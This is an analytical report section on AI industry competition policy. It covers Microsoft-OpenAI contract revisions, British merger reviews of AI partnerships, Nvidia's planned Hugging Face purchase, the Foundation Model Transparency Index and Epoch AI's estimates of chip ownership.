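The FTC's account of exclusivity began to go out of date days after the report came out, when Microsoft and OpenAI replaced Azure's exclusive position with a right of first refusal. This let Microsoft choose to supply new computing capacity before OpenAI went elsewhere. Larger changes followed in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its for-profit business, and in April 2026. Microsoft published summaries of the new terms (Microsoft, 2025, 2026) but not the contracts.

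| Term | FTC report, January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own computing | Azure is the exclusive cloud | No right of first refusal for Microsoft; OpenAI will buy a further $250 billion of Azure services | Azure is the "primary" cloud |
| Sales of OpenAI's models | Terms not set out by company | API on Azure only, except for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, normally on Azure first |
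| Microsoft's license | Broad access, details redacted | Models and products through 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Models and products through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Details redacted | Until an expert panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same rate, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's stake | Nature of ownership not public | About 27%, worth roughly $135 billion | Still a major shareholder |

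Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Several of Microsoft's rights lasted until OpenAI reached AGI, so outsiders could not tell when they would expire. The October terms required an independent panel to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. In April the companies made the revenue payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) took this to mean that the AGI condition was gone, which makes the payments much easier to assess because they now have an end date.

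In the October announcement, Microsoft listed things that OpenAI "can now" do or "is now able" to do, including supplying its API to US national security customers on any cloud, releasing some models for anyone to download, and developing some products with other companies. This suggests that the previous terms had restricted all of these. Such consent rights are the kind that matter most in an assessment of dependence, and the FTC's published text does not attribute them to this partnership. The announcement also said that Microsoft "can now" pursue AGI by itself or with other partners, so Microsoft had apparently accepted limits on competing with OpenAI.

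Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that in April Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in return no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Press reports such as *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* put the rate at 20%, but the companies have not disclosed the cap on these payments, so the total cost to OpenAI is unknown.

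Only some of the changes reduced OpenAI's dependence. Contract terms no longer require it to use one cloud, and its customers can now buy its models elsewhere. But OpenAI's October commitment to spend $250 billion on Azure is about 18 times what Microsoft had invested by the FTC report. That commitment could hold OpenAI to Azure about as firmly as the exclusivity clause did, depending on how long OpenAI has to spend the money and what happens if it does not. Microsoft announced neither of those terms, and the companies did not mention the commitment in their April summary.

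Microsoft has become a stronger rival because it is free to develop the most advanced AI by itself while keeping a license to OpenAI's models and products for years. The October terms also gave it rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the verification of AGI, whichever came first. Those rights covered models that OpenAI intended only for internal use, which competitors and most regulators cannot see. The FTC's warning about information has therefore held up much better than its description of exclusivity.

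Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of the total. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licenses and Surface devices. Losing OpenAI would hurt Microsoft badly, which gives OpenAI bargaining power that an assessment of only the developer's dependence would miss.

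## Merger tests applied to AI partnerships and the Hugging Face purchase

The FTC's study described the partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, but a study cannot block a deal or attach conditions to it. Authorities usually do that through merger law, which requires them to measure a deal to determine whether they can review it. The common measures are the target's turnover, the firms' combined share of some product, and how much control the buyer gains. An AI deal can fall outside all three because a young developer may have little revenue, nobody publishes reliable market shares, and a cloud provider can gain influence without buying voting shares.

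In Britain, the CMA tested five AI deals in 2024 and 2025 and published its reasoning on each.

### How Britain decides what counts as a merger

The CMA first had to show that two businesses had "ceased to be distinct", meaning that one had gained some control over the other. It also had to show either that the acquired business had UK turnover above £70 million, or that the two businesses together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the deal had increased that share. For a completed deal, the CMA generally had four months to act from completion or from when the deal's main facts became known.

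Control has three levels. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, for example by vetoing proposals. The next is de facto control, the ability to decide that policy without a legal majority. The highest is a controlling interest, which is outright legal control. As the law firm Macfarlanes explains, moving from a lower level to a higher one also counts as a merger.

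| Deal | Decision | Control | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | Not decided | Outside merger law |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Microsoft acquired a business by hiring its team | Turnover too low; 60–70% share of UK visits to chatbot websites | Reviewed and cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | Turnover too low; no 25% share found | Outside merger law |
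| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Turnover too low; share not decided | Outside merger law |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control | Not decided | Outside merger law |

The multibillion-dollar investments in OpenAI and Anthropic did not qualify, and Microsoft's hiring of a team was the only deal that did.

### Influence over Mistral and Anthropic

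Microsoft bought €15 million of Mistral bonds that would convert into shares at a later funding round. Mistral was worth about $2 billion, so the stake would have been under 1%. CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) found that Microsoft had no board seat and no special veto. Mistral bought most of its compute elsewhere, and its distribution deal with Microsoft was not exclusive. The think tank ITIF's *Comments to the Competition and Markets Authority Regarding the Microsoft-Mistral AI Partnership* (2024) had argued, rightly on these figures, that the deal did not meet the legal criteria and that the CMA should leave it alone.

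The case is more useful for the CMA's statement that a compute agreement could give the supplier material influence if it was exclusive or restricted how the developer sold its technology. The law firm Weil noted that the CMA had previously tested the limits of material influence mainly on minority shareholdings, and that the AI cases let it consider contracts too.

Anthropic was a harder case because two powerful suppliers had also invested in it. Amazon had invested $4 billion in notes that could convert into non-voting shares, and had become Anthropic's primary cloud provider. It could also advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* discloses that Amazon would get first notice of any potential change of control over Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA blacked out this right in the full decision.

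The CMA never decided whether these rights amounted to material influence. CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million. Only the target's turnover counted, so Amazon's worldwide sales of $575 billion were irrelevant. The CMA then tried various ways of describing the two companies' products and measuring their shares, but no share reached 25%. The share test suits mergers between rivals, since both firms must supply (or buy) the same kind of thing. Amazon and Anthropic both offered models, but Amazon was mainly Anthropic's supplier, distributor and investor.

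Two months later the CMA did the opposite with Google's investment in the same developer. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) decided the question of control and left the share of supply open. Google had non-voting shares, no board seat, and consultation rights that were the same as or similar to those of other investors. The CMA read a large volume of internal documents and found that the companies were in frequent contact, mostly on technical matters. It also gave weight to Anthropic's other sources of compute, above all Amazon.

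This is convincing on Google. But it leaves the public with an answer about Anthropic's secondary cloud provider and none about its primary one.

The Google case also exposed a problem with relying on announcements. Google's consultation rights were in a side letter, which the companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of the rights in April 2024, through its inquiry into Amazon.

### Estimating Inflection's share without sales figures

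In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, a startup that made a chatbot called Pi. It also paid for a license to Inflection's technology and for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Microsoft argued that it had not acquired a business, since Inflection still owned Pi and could keep developing it. The CMA disagreed, holding in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that a team and its know-how can be a business if they let the same work continue under a new owner.

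Inflection's UK turnover was too low to meet the turnover test for merger review, so the CMA needed the companies to have a combined share of supply of at least 25%. British law lets the CMA choose any reasonable description of the product supplied, which need not be a market in the economic sense. The CMA chose AI chatbots and measured shares by UK visits to their websites, using estimates from the web traffic company SimilarWeb for February 2024, the last full month before the deal.

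ChatGPT had 60–70% of visits to the 14 chatbots in the data, Google's Gemini 10–20% and Character.ai 5–10%. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had 0–5%. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because it believed Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. That gave Microsoft and Inflection a combined share of 60–70%. Without ChatGPT, their share would have been at most 10%, and the CMA would have needed another measure to take the case.

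Microsoft had chosen the 14 chatbots itself, on what it called an ad hoc basis, so the CMA also checked whether including others could change the result. For a 60–70% share of the listed visits to be less than 25% of all visits, the unlisted chatbots would have needed at least 1.4 times as many visits as the 14 combined, which is very unlikely.

The measure itself has worse problems. Microsoft pointed out that website visits leave out phone apps and any use of Copilot inside its other software. They also count a quick question the same as an hour of work. The alternatives were poor too. Microsoft offered a share of revenue based on a research firm's estimate for the whole industry, but gave no figure for Inflection because Microsoft believed the startup was not yet earning money from its products. The CMA collected monthly user numbers, but some important companies were missing.

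The CMA relied on web data to decide whether it could review the deal, but relied on it much less to decide whether the deal harmed competition. On harm, it put little weight on exact shares and looked at rank and growth, which was a sensible way to use a rough proxy. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots, and its visits barely grew between January and April while many rivals' visits grew materially. Competitors did not regard Pi as a significant threat and could easily have copied its features. The CMA cleared the deal.

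The published ranges are too wide for an outsider to apply the American test. If Microsoft and OpenAI together had 65% of visits, adding Pi would raise the HHI by 2 × 65 × Pi's share. A share of about 0.8% would be enough to pass the US guidelines' 100-point mark, and Pi's share could have been above or below that.

### Why Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was not a new merger

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Microsoft announced that it had hired him and offered jobs to any staff who wanted to follow him. OpenAI announced his return four days after the dismissal. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it, and in December it invited comments on the partnership.

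The CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment, of $1 billion, in July 2019. Microsoft accepted this, but the time limit for reviewing that investment had long passed. The CMA had not investigated in 2019 because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023, after Microsoft sent it a note about a further agreement, it again declined to investigate because the influence was not new.

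In 2019 OpenAI had no UK sales to measure, and by the time ChatGPT made it important, the change in control was more than three years old. The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft had since increased its control enough to decide OpenAI's policy.

It considered three ways in which Microsoft might have done so:

- **Money.** Microsoft was the largest investor and had used that position to exert considerable influence. But it could not appoint a director. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors that included several new ones, and it also arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks.
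- **Compute.** Microsoft could exert heavy pressure here. Something it had done, which the CMA blacked out, had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products. In January 2025, however, Microsoft loosened its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, and OpenAI announced a project to build data centers with other partners.
- **Rights over technology.** In 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a plan to work with a company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the plan did not go ahead. OpenAI did reach an agreement with Apple, which Microsoft cited as proof of OpenAI's independence. The CMA found that Microsoft seemed to have been content with that deal, so it is weak proof.

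The evidence on Altman's return was also mixed. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of his dismissal, and OpenAI's employees organized the petition in which most of them threatened to quit. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but concluded that Microsoft influenced events without driving them.

The CMA found a "high degree of material influence" but not de facto control, so it concluded that there was no new merger. It did not examine whether the partnership harmed competition, and it warned that its decision did not mean there were no concerns.

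The legal reasoning is sound, since a company that can raise billions elsewhere and act against its main investor's interests still decides its own policy. The timing is less reassuring, because the CMA gave particular weight to contract changes announced about six weeks before its decision. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the regulator formally opened the inquiry on March 4, 2025 and closed it the next day, 15 months after inviting comments. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that critics suspected government pressure to support economic growth had affected the outcome. The published reasoning does not show this, but the CMA blacked out so much evidence that outsiders cannot check how close the decision was.

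The companies' accounts also changed. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's potential levers over five critical inputs. A voluntary interview early in the inquiry would have produced only the first answer.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data, most of them free to use. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy the company for about $12.9 billion. *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reported that $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining staff. The site hosts more than 3 million models, and more than 18 million developers use it. Nvidia is paying roughly 86 times Hugging Face's revenue of about $150 million.

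Market shares are of little use in assessing this deal. Nvidia mainly sells chips and Hugging Face mainly distributes models, so combining them would barely change the HHI for either product. The concern is that a dominant chipmaker would control the place where developers find models. Nvidia could, for example, make models easier to run on its own chips than on a rival's, or use download data to see which competitors were becoming more popular.

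The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" by buying Hugging Face and whether it could use the site to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Hugging Face's low revenue does not keep the purchase from review, because American merger law looks mainly at a deal's value. By October 29 the department had not publicly announced a second request, the demand for documents that begins an in-depth review.

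The questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia. 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* lists Nvidia's purchases of two software companies, Run:ai and SchedMD, and its deal with the chip startup Groq. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hired its top executives without buying the company. Officials are reportedly examining whether Nvidia chose that structure to avoid a merger review. The CMA's reasoning on Microsoft's similarly structured deal with Inflection shows that an authority can treat such a deal as a merger.

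Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open and to let it go on supporting other companies' chips, clouds and AI products. Outsiders could check part of that promise by testing whether models on the site still run well on rival chips, but they could not easily see how Nvidia used the site's data. Nvidia expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027, and it could change its mind after that unless an authority makes the promise a condition of approval.

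### The EU threshold and the Run:ai ruling

European interest in the deal is partly political. Hugging Face has French founders, and Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026) discussed Europe's control over its own AI. France also has a separate antitrust investigation into Nvidia.

However, the European Commission does not automatically get to review the purchase. The usual EU test requires the companies to have combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them to have EU turnover above €250 million each. Nvidia easily passes, but Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is below €250 million. An alternative test has lower thresholds but still requires two companies to have EU turnover of €100 million each, which Hugging Face could reach only if most of its revenue came from Europe.

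The Commission can still review a smaller deal if a member state refers it. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that a national authority cannot refer a merger that it has no power to review under its own law. The case concerned Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, and the cancer-test company Grail.

Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers use AI chips more efficiently, is a test of when national authorities can still refer smaller deals to the European Commission. The deal fell below the normal EU and Italian turnover thresholds. But Italian law lets the national authority call in some smaller deals that might harm competition, and it used that power before referring this one to the Commission. The Commission approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024. Nvidia sued anyway, arguing that the Commission should not have accepted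 the referral.

The EU's General Court is due to rule on December 16, 2026. If the Commission wins, any member state with a similar power could try to refer the Hugging Face purchase. If Nvidia wins, the Commission would probably need a referral from a country whose ordinary rules cover the deal. Germany and Austria, for instance, can review some mergers based on their price if the target does enough business there. The losing side could appeal, so the rules may still be unsettled when Nvidia hopes to close.

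### The case for turnover thresholds

With turnover thresholds, a company can usually tell from its accounts whether it must notify a deal, and an authority can quickly check the answer. Safety laws for AI developers use revenue thresholds partly for the same reason. The call-in powers that Nvidia is challenging are much less predictable, because a buyer cannot know in advance whether an official will see a risk.

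The case outcomes also support restraint. The CMA spent months reviewing the Inflection deal before clearing it, and the Commission did the same with Run:ai. None of the five British inquiries led to a remedy. Startups often hope to sell to a larger company, and the risk of an unexpected review makes them worth less to investors.

But a company that gives its product away or has not started selling it can be important despite low turnover. OpenAI had no UK sales in 2019, when Microsoft gained influence over it, and Hugging Face has 18 million users and little revenue. A threshold based on price would be almost as certain as one based on turnover, since the price is in the contract, and it would catch a $12.9 billion purchase at once. It would work less well for partnerships, because companies can divide the value of a deal among license fees, cloud credits and hiring packages, and US notification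 rules generally exempt purchases of non-voting shares.

Since January 2025 Britain's CMA has been able to review a deal under a new test, which is met if one company supplies at least 33% of some product in the UK and has UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a sufficient link to the country. The two need not sell the same product, and the other company needs no minimum revenue. Nvidia would very likely meet this test through its AI chips. Amazon, one of Britain's two largest cloud providers, might have met it too, in which case the CMA would have had to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

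## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Officials saw the contracts behind a handful of deals through compulsory orders and merger inquiries, but everyone else has to rely on what developers choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much they publish. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and at other universities launched it in October 2023. Two of them had also built Ecosystem Graphs, the database the CMA used for its count of models.

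The index scores each developer out of 100. The average was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. Most of the latest drop comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored, not from companies becoming less open.

### How the researchers score a company

The index scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the developer discloses how much compute it used for the final training run. Each yes earns one point, so publishing a list of changes to the model counts as much as disclosing the training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) sorts the latest indicators into 34 on what goes into a model, such as data and compute, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it and what rules apply to them.

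For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies, looking for prominent models and a mix of countries and business types. Seven agreed to write a transparency report, which addresses each indicator for the company's flagship model. The team judged six others too important to leave out and wrote their reports from public documents. It did not score the remaining ten. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined, so the index does not cover three of the six companies in the CMA's map of partnerships. One company that declined told the team it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said it was too busy.

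The team also used an AI agent to search the six companies' websites and documents. On average, it found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that the researchers had found on 8. Some of what it returned was irrelevant, so people checked all of it.

Two researchers then scored each of the 1,300 answers separately. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Every company received its draft scores, including those that had not written a report, and had a week to make a first reply. On average, each company clarified, corrected or updated about 19 answers, and its score rose by almost 10 points. The score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose by 19 points.

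| Company | 2025 score | Change from 2024 | Who wrote the report | Compute indicators met (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company | 9 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company | 9 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company | 2 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Index team | 0 |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company | 1 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Index team | 4 |
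| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company | 2 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Index team | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Index team | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Index team | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | New | Index team | 1 |

### How much of the 2025 fall is real

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, so its average is fairly easy to compare with the first edition's. In 2025 the team changed both the companies and the indicators.

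The average score of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by roughly 6 points, from about 55 to 49, while the overall average fell by 17. The other 11 points come from changes in which companies were included. The five companies that dropped out after 2024 had averaged roughly 63, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5.

The 6-point fall is also uncertain, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36. Some became harder. A developer could once earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Others became easier, since developers now have to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them. Results on the nine unchanged indicators would make the cleanest comparison, but Wan and colleagues give only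 examples of how answers changed, not totals.

The way the team gathered information also changed. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that write their own reports can include previously unpublished facts, and in 2025 those companies scored an average of 54, compared with 25 for companies whose reports the team wrote. Part of that gap probably exists because companies unwilling to write a report also publish less. On six indicators that depend on public material, such as whether anyone can download the model, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

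Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 also reflects a change in the model being scored. In 2024 the team scored a model that anyone could download, and in 2025 it scored one that Mistral did not offer for download.

Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is harder to attribute to changes in the index's method, because Meta wrote its own report both times and lost points in all three groups of indicators. Three companies also disclosed less than before, regardless of how the index scored them. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 but not on Llama 4. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but withheld the answer in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions.

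Company participation also fell. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of contacted companies submitted reports in 2024 and 30% did in 2025.

Disclosure by the same companies probably declined, slightly for most of them and sharply for Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. IBM and Writer disclosed much more. The six companies scored in all three editions still averaged about 43 in 2025, up from about 36 in 2023, though scores based on different indicators may not be comparable.

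### What developers withhold about competition

Many of the indicators, such as those on data workers' pay or the reporting of security flaws, would be of little use to a competition authority, but seven would help directly.

| Indicator | Companies that met it in 2025 (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | 2 (IBM, Writer) |
| Compute including research and experiments | 2 (IBM, Writer) |
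| Type and number of chips | 4 (AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, IBM, Writer) |
| Cost of building the model | 2 (IBM, Writer) |
| Compute provider | 9 (all except Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI) |
| Amount of usage | At least 1 (Writer), but no company published detailed figures |
| Split between consumer and enterprise use | Between 1 and 9 (IBM did; Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI did not) |

Wan and colleagues do not state the counts for chips or for the last two rows. Those counts follow from the scores they published for groups of indicators and their comments on individual companies.

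Nine companies disclosed their compute provider, but seven of them said they used their own data centers. Only AI21 Labs and Writer named outside suppliers, and between them they listed Amazon, Google and the smaller cloud company Lambda. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose reliance on cloud providers the FTC studied, did not earn the point for this disclosure.

OpenAI's change is especially unhelpful. The company named Azure in 2024, when Azure was already known to be its exclusive cloud, but withheld the answer after that exclusivity ended, when it would have been informative. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists all nine compute indicators as "Not disclosed."

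The public sometimes has relevant information even when a company scores zero on an indicator. Anthropic had announced its cloud partnerships with Amazon and Google, but probably missed the point because it did not identify the provider for the model being scored. Outside researchers, including Epoch AI, also estimate, without the companies' help, who owns and uses AI chips.

The two companies that disclosed their training compute are not frontier developers. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM reported that the final run for Granite 3.0 8B used 5.66 × 10²³ operations and 832,102 H100 hours. Meta reported 7.38 million H100 hours for Llama 4, almost nine times as many. Wan and colleagues noted that developers disclose the least about compute for the models that probably used the most.

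IBM's answers show how much a count of the final training run can miss. IBM estimated that the whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, took 5.30 × 10²⁴ operations, about nine times the final run of the 8B model, though the family also includes other models. It put the full cost of the 8B model at $10 million, of which the final run was $2 million, so a company that could afford only the final run would be far from able to enter the market.

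Usage figures would be the most useful data for calculating market shares, but they are almost entirely missing. Writer met all five indicators on usage data, yet Wan and colleagues report that companies such as Writer and IBM said they lacked information about how customers used their models. The scoring rules often allow a developer to earn a point by saying that it does not have the data.

Google gave the fullest defense of withholding information, arguing that compute figures, combined with details of a model's design and data, could help competitors work out its methods and help attackers find weaknesses. The concern about competitors is plausible, since they would learn something from knowing how efficiently Google trains its models, but the indicator requires only one significant figure, which reveals little. The argument also does not justify withholding the name of a cloud provider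 or the number of users. Anthropic's standard answer, given for 27 indicators, was that the information was proprietary.

Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, scored between 31 and 46. OpenAI and Anthropic had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates disclosures, though an antitrust authority might wonder whether rivals had agreed on what to withhold. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking and see little benefit in a high one. The companies also face similar lawsuits over training data, which would make them cautious even without an agreement.

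### What a high score does not mean

The index scores whether a company has given an adequate answer, not whether the answer is true. IBM stated that it trained Granite 3.0 8B on 768 H100 chips over 120 days. Running every chip the whole time would have taken about 2.2 million chip-hours (768 × 120 × 24), but IBM reported only 832,102. It may have paused the run or used fewer chips for part of it. IBM still earned full points for duration and hardware because it had stated the required figures.

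Wan and colleagues accept only official company statements as evidence, partly because companies may not have confirmed press reports. That rule keeps rumors out, but it leaves the index dependent on each company's account of its own conduct. The team publishes every answer with its reason for the score so that outsiders can look for errors. An auditor or a regulator with legal powers would still have to test the figures against internal records.

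A company can also score well without revealing what an authority needs. IBM earned a point on the number of people using its products by explaining that it did not have the figures, partly because many customers run the software on their own computers. It earned another for saying that it could not name its government customers without their consent. The index gives credit for such answers when a developer depends on someone else for the information or a contract forbids disclosure. This is fair to the developer, and an admission that only the cloud provider knows the energy use is useful. But IBM's score of 95 therefore measures its candor and cooperation, and does not mean that it disclosed 95% of the facts.

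A score also does not indicate market position. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which the French authority estimates dominate the market for AI agents, scored 35, 41 and 46. The top three scorers are IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses. No indicator covers a developer's total revenue, its investors' rights, or the price and exclusivity of its cloud contracts, so a developer could score 100 and leave most of the questions about dependence unanswered. The scores also largely exclude internal models, because the team assesses one released flagship per company.

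A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that let others run it, and still disclose little else. The five developers that published weights averaged 50, against 35 for the eight that did not, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for that lead. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30, below the closed developers. Weights reveal a model's size and design but not what data went into it, who supplied the compute or how many people use it. Open weights earn just one point, although they can matter a great deal for competition because other companies can run and sell the model.

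The researchers disclose their ties to the industry they score. Stanford's AI institute has partnerships with Google and IBM, and Kevin Klyman, one of the leading researchers, joined Google in October 2025. The researchers say that the partnerships did not affect the scores and that the team settled the scores before Klyman moved. They also concede that some indicators may reflect Western assumptions, for instance about how companies work with governments, although a Chinese speaker did an extra search for Alibaba and DeepSeek.

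### Whether the index changes what companies publish

The best evidence that the index increases disclosure comes from 2024. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators in their reports that year, and several set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. In 2025 IBM modeled almost all its answers on examples the index team had provided. Eight of that year's 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would provide such protection had made nothing public about it by the end of 2024. The two lists of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the index.

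These gains depend on companies that choose to take part. Business customers that build products on someone else's model have reason to want documentation, so IBM and Writer might have published more even without a ranking, and there is no comparison group to test this. The effect looks weak among the companies that most need watching. Meta and OpenAI led the six long-tracked companies in 2023 but now score 23 and 13 points lower, respectively. They would have had the most reason to defend their places if embarrassment over a published ranking were a strong motive.

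Wan and colleagues did not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque subjects, and they raised the possibility of legal requirements. They expected scores to rise from 2026 because the EU's AI Act obliges developers to publish a summary of their training data. The summary would help answer questions about who controls data, but not questions about compute or usage, and any improvement in scores would be due more to the law than to the index.

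The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) published the same study, with the same models, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Companies chose those models as of May 2025. They include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 (Stanford CRFM, 2025), all of which newer models have since replaced.

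## Epoch AI's estimates of who owns and who uses AI chips

Frontier developers disclose little about their compute, so the research group Epoch AI estimates it from other evidence. It counts the chips manufacturers sold, works out who bought them, and separately estimates how much processing power five leading developers use.

Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, which owns almost none, probably used more than any other developer. The ownership figures start from chipmakers' published accounts and are fairly reliable. The five usage figures vary a lot in quality, and two depend heavily on guesses.

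### Counting chips from sales revenue

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI chips and servers every quarter and comments on which products sold best. Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip models and divides each part by an estimated price to estimate how many were sold. For example, Nvidia sold $11 billion of its Blackwell generation of chips in the quarter that ended in January 2025. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, that is between 260,000 and 330,000 chips.

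Prices are harder to determine than revenue, because large buyers negotiate discounts and Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. Epoch therefore gives each uncertain input a range and runs the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. It reports the median and a 90% interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of an interval is typically about twice the bottom.

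Google buys its own AI chips, called TPUs, through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch works from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, and custom chips made up roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion. Google probably accounted for about 90% of the $13 billion, or roughly $12 billion. To convert this revenue into a number of chips, Epoch estimates the price of each type of TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the production cost. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500.

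The chips differ in computing power, so Epoch converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by 1,979 trillion, the number for Nvidia's H100. Amazon's Trainium2 performs about 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 H100e. Google's newest TPU in the data counts as 2.3.

H100e is based on a chip's rated speed. It does not account for memory, data transfer speed or software quality, so two fleets with the same H100e can do different amounts of useful work. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training models, which depends mainly on raw calculation. It is less reliable for running them.

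Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave figures that can be compared with Epoch's Nvidia estimates. He said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding sales to China. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model's combined count is only about 2% too low, but a Blackwell has about 2.5 times the computing power of a Hopper, so the shortfall in computing power is closer to 7%.

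That is close, but the Hopper figure is not an independent test, because Epoch AI (2026) already had Huang's numbers and slightly raised its price assumptions when a corrected version of the model produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed.

### Assigning the chips to owners

Nvidia's filings identify large customers by letter, but this is of little help in determining who owns the chips, since many of those customers are server makers that pass the chips on. Nvidia also says how much of its data-center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually around half. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates. For example, Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, or about 21% of data-center revenue.

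Epoch then checks the shares against each company's capital spending. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen while Meta was rushing to build AI data centers, so Epoch raised Meta's share to about 13%. This is a sensible judgment, but another analyst could reasonably have chosen 12% or 15%.

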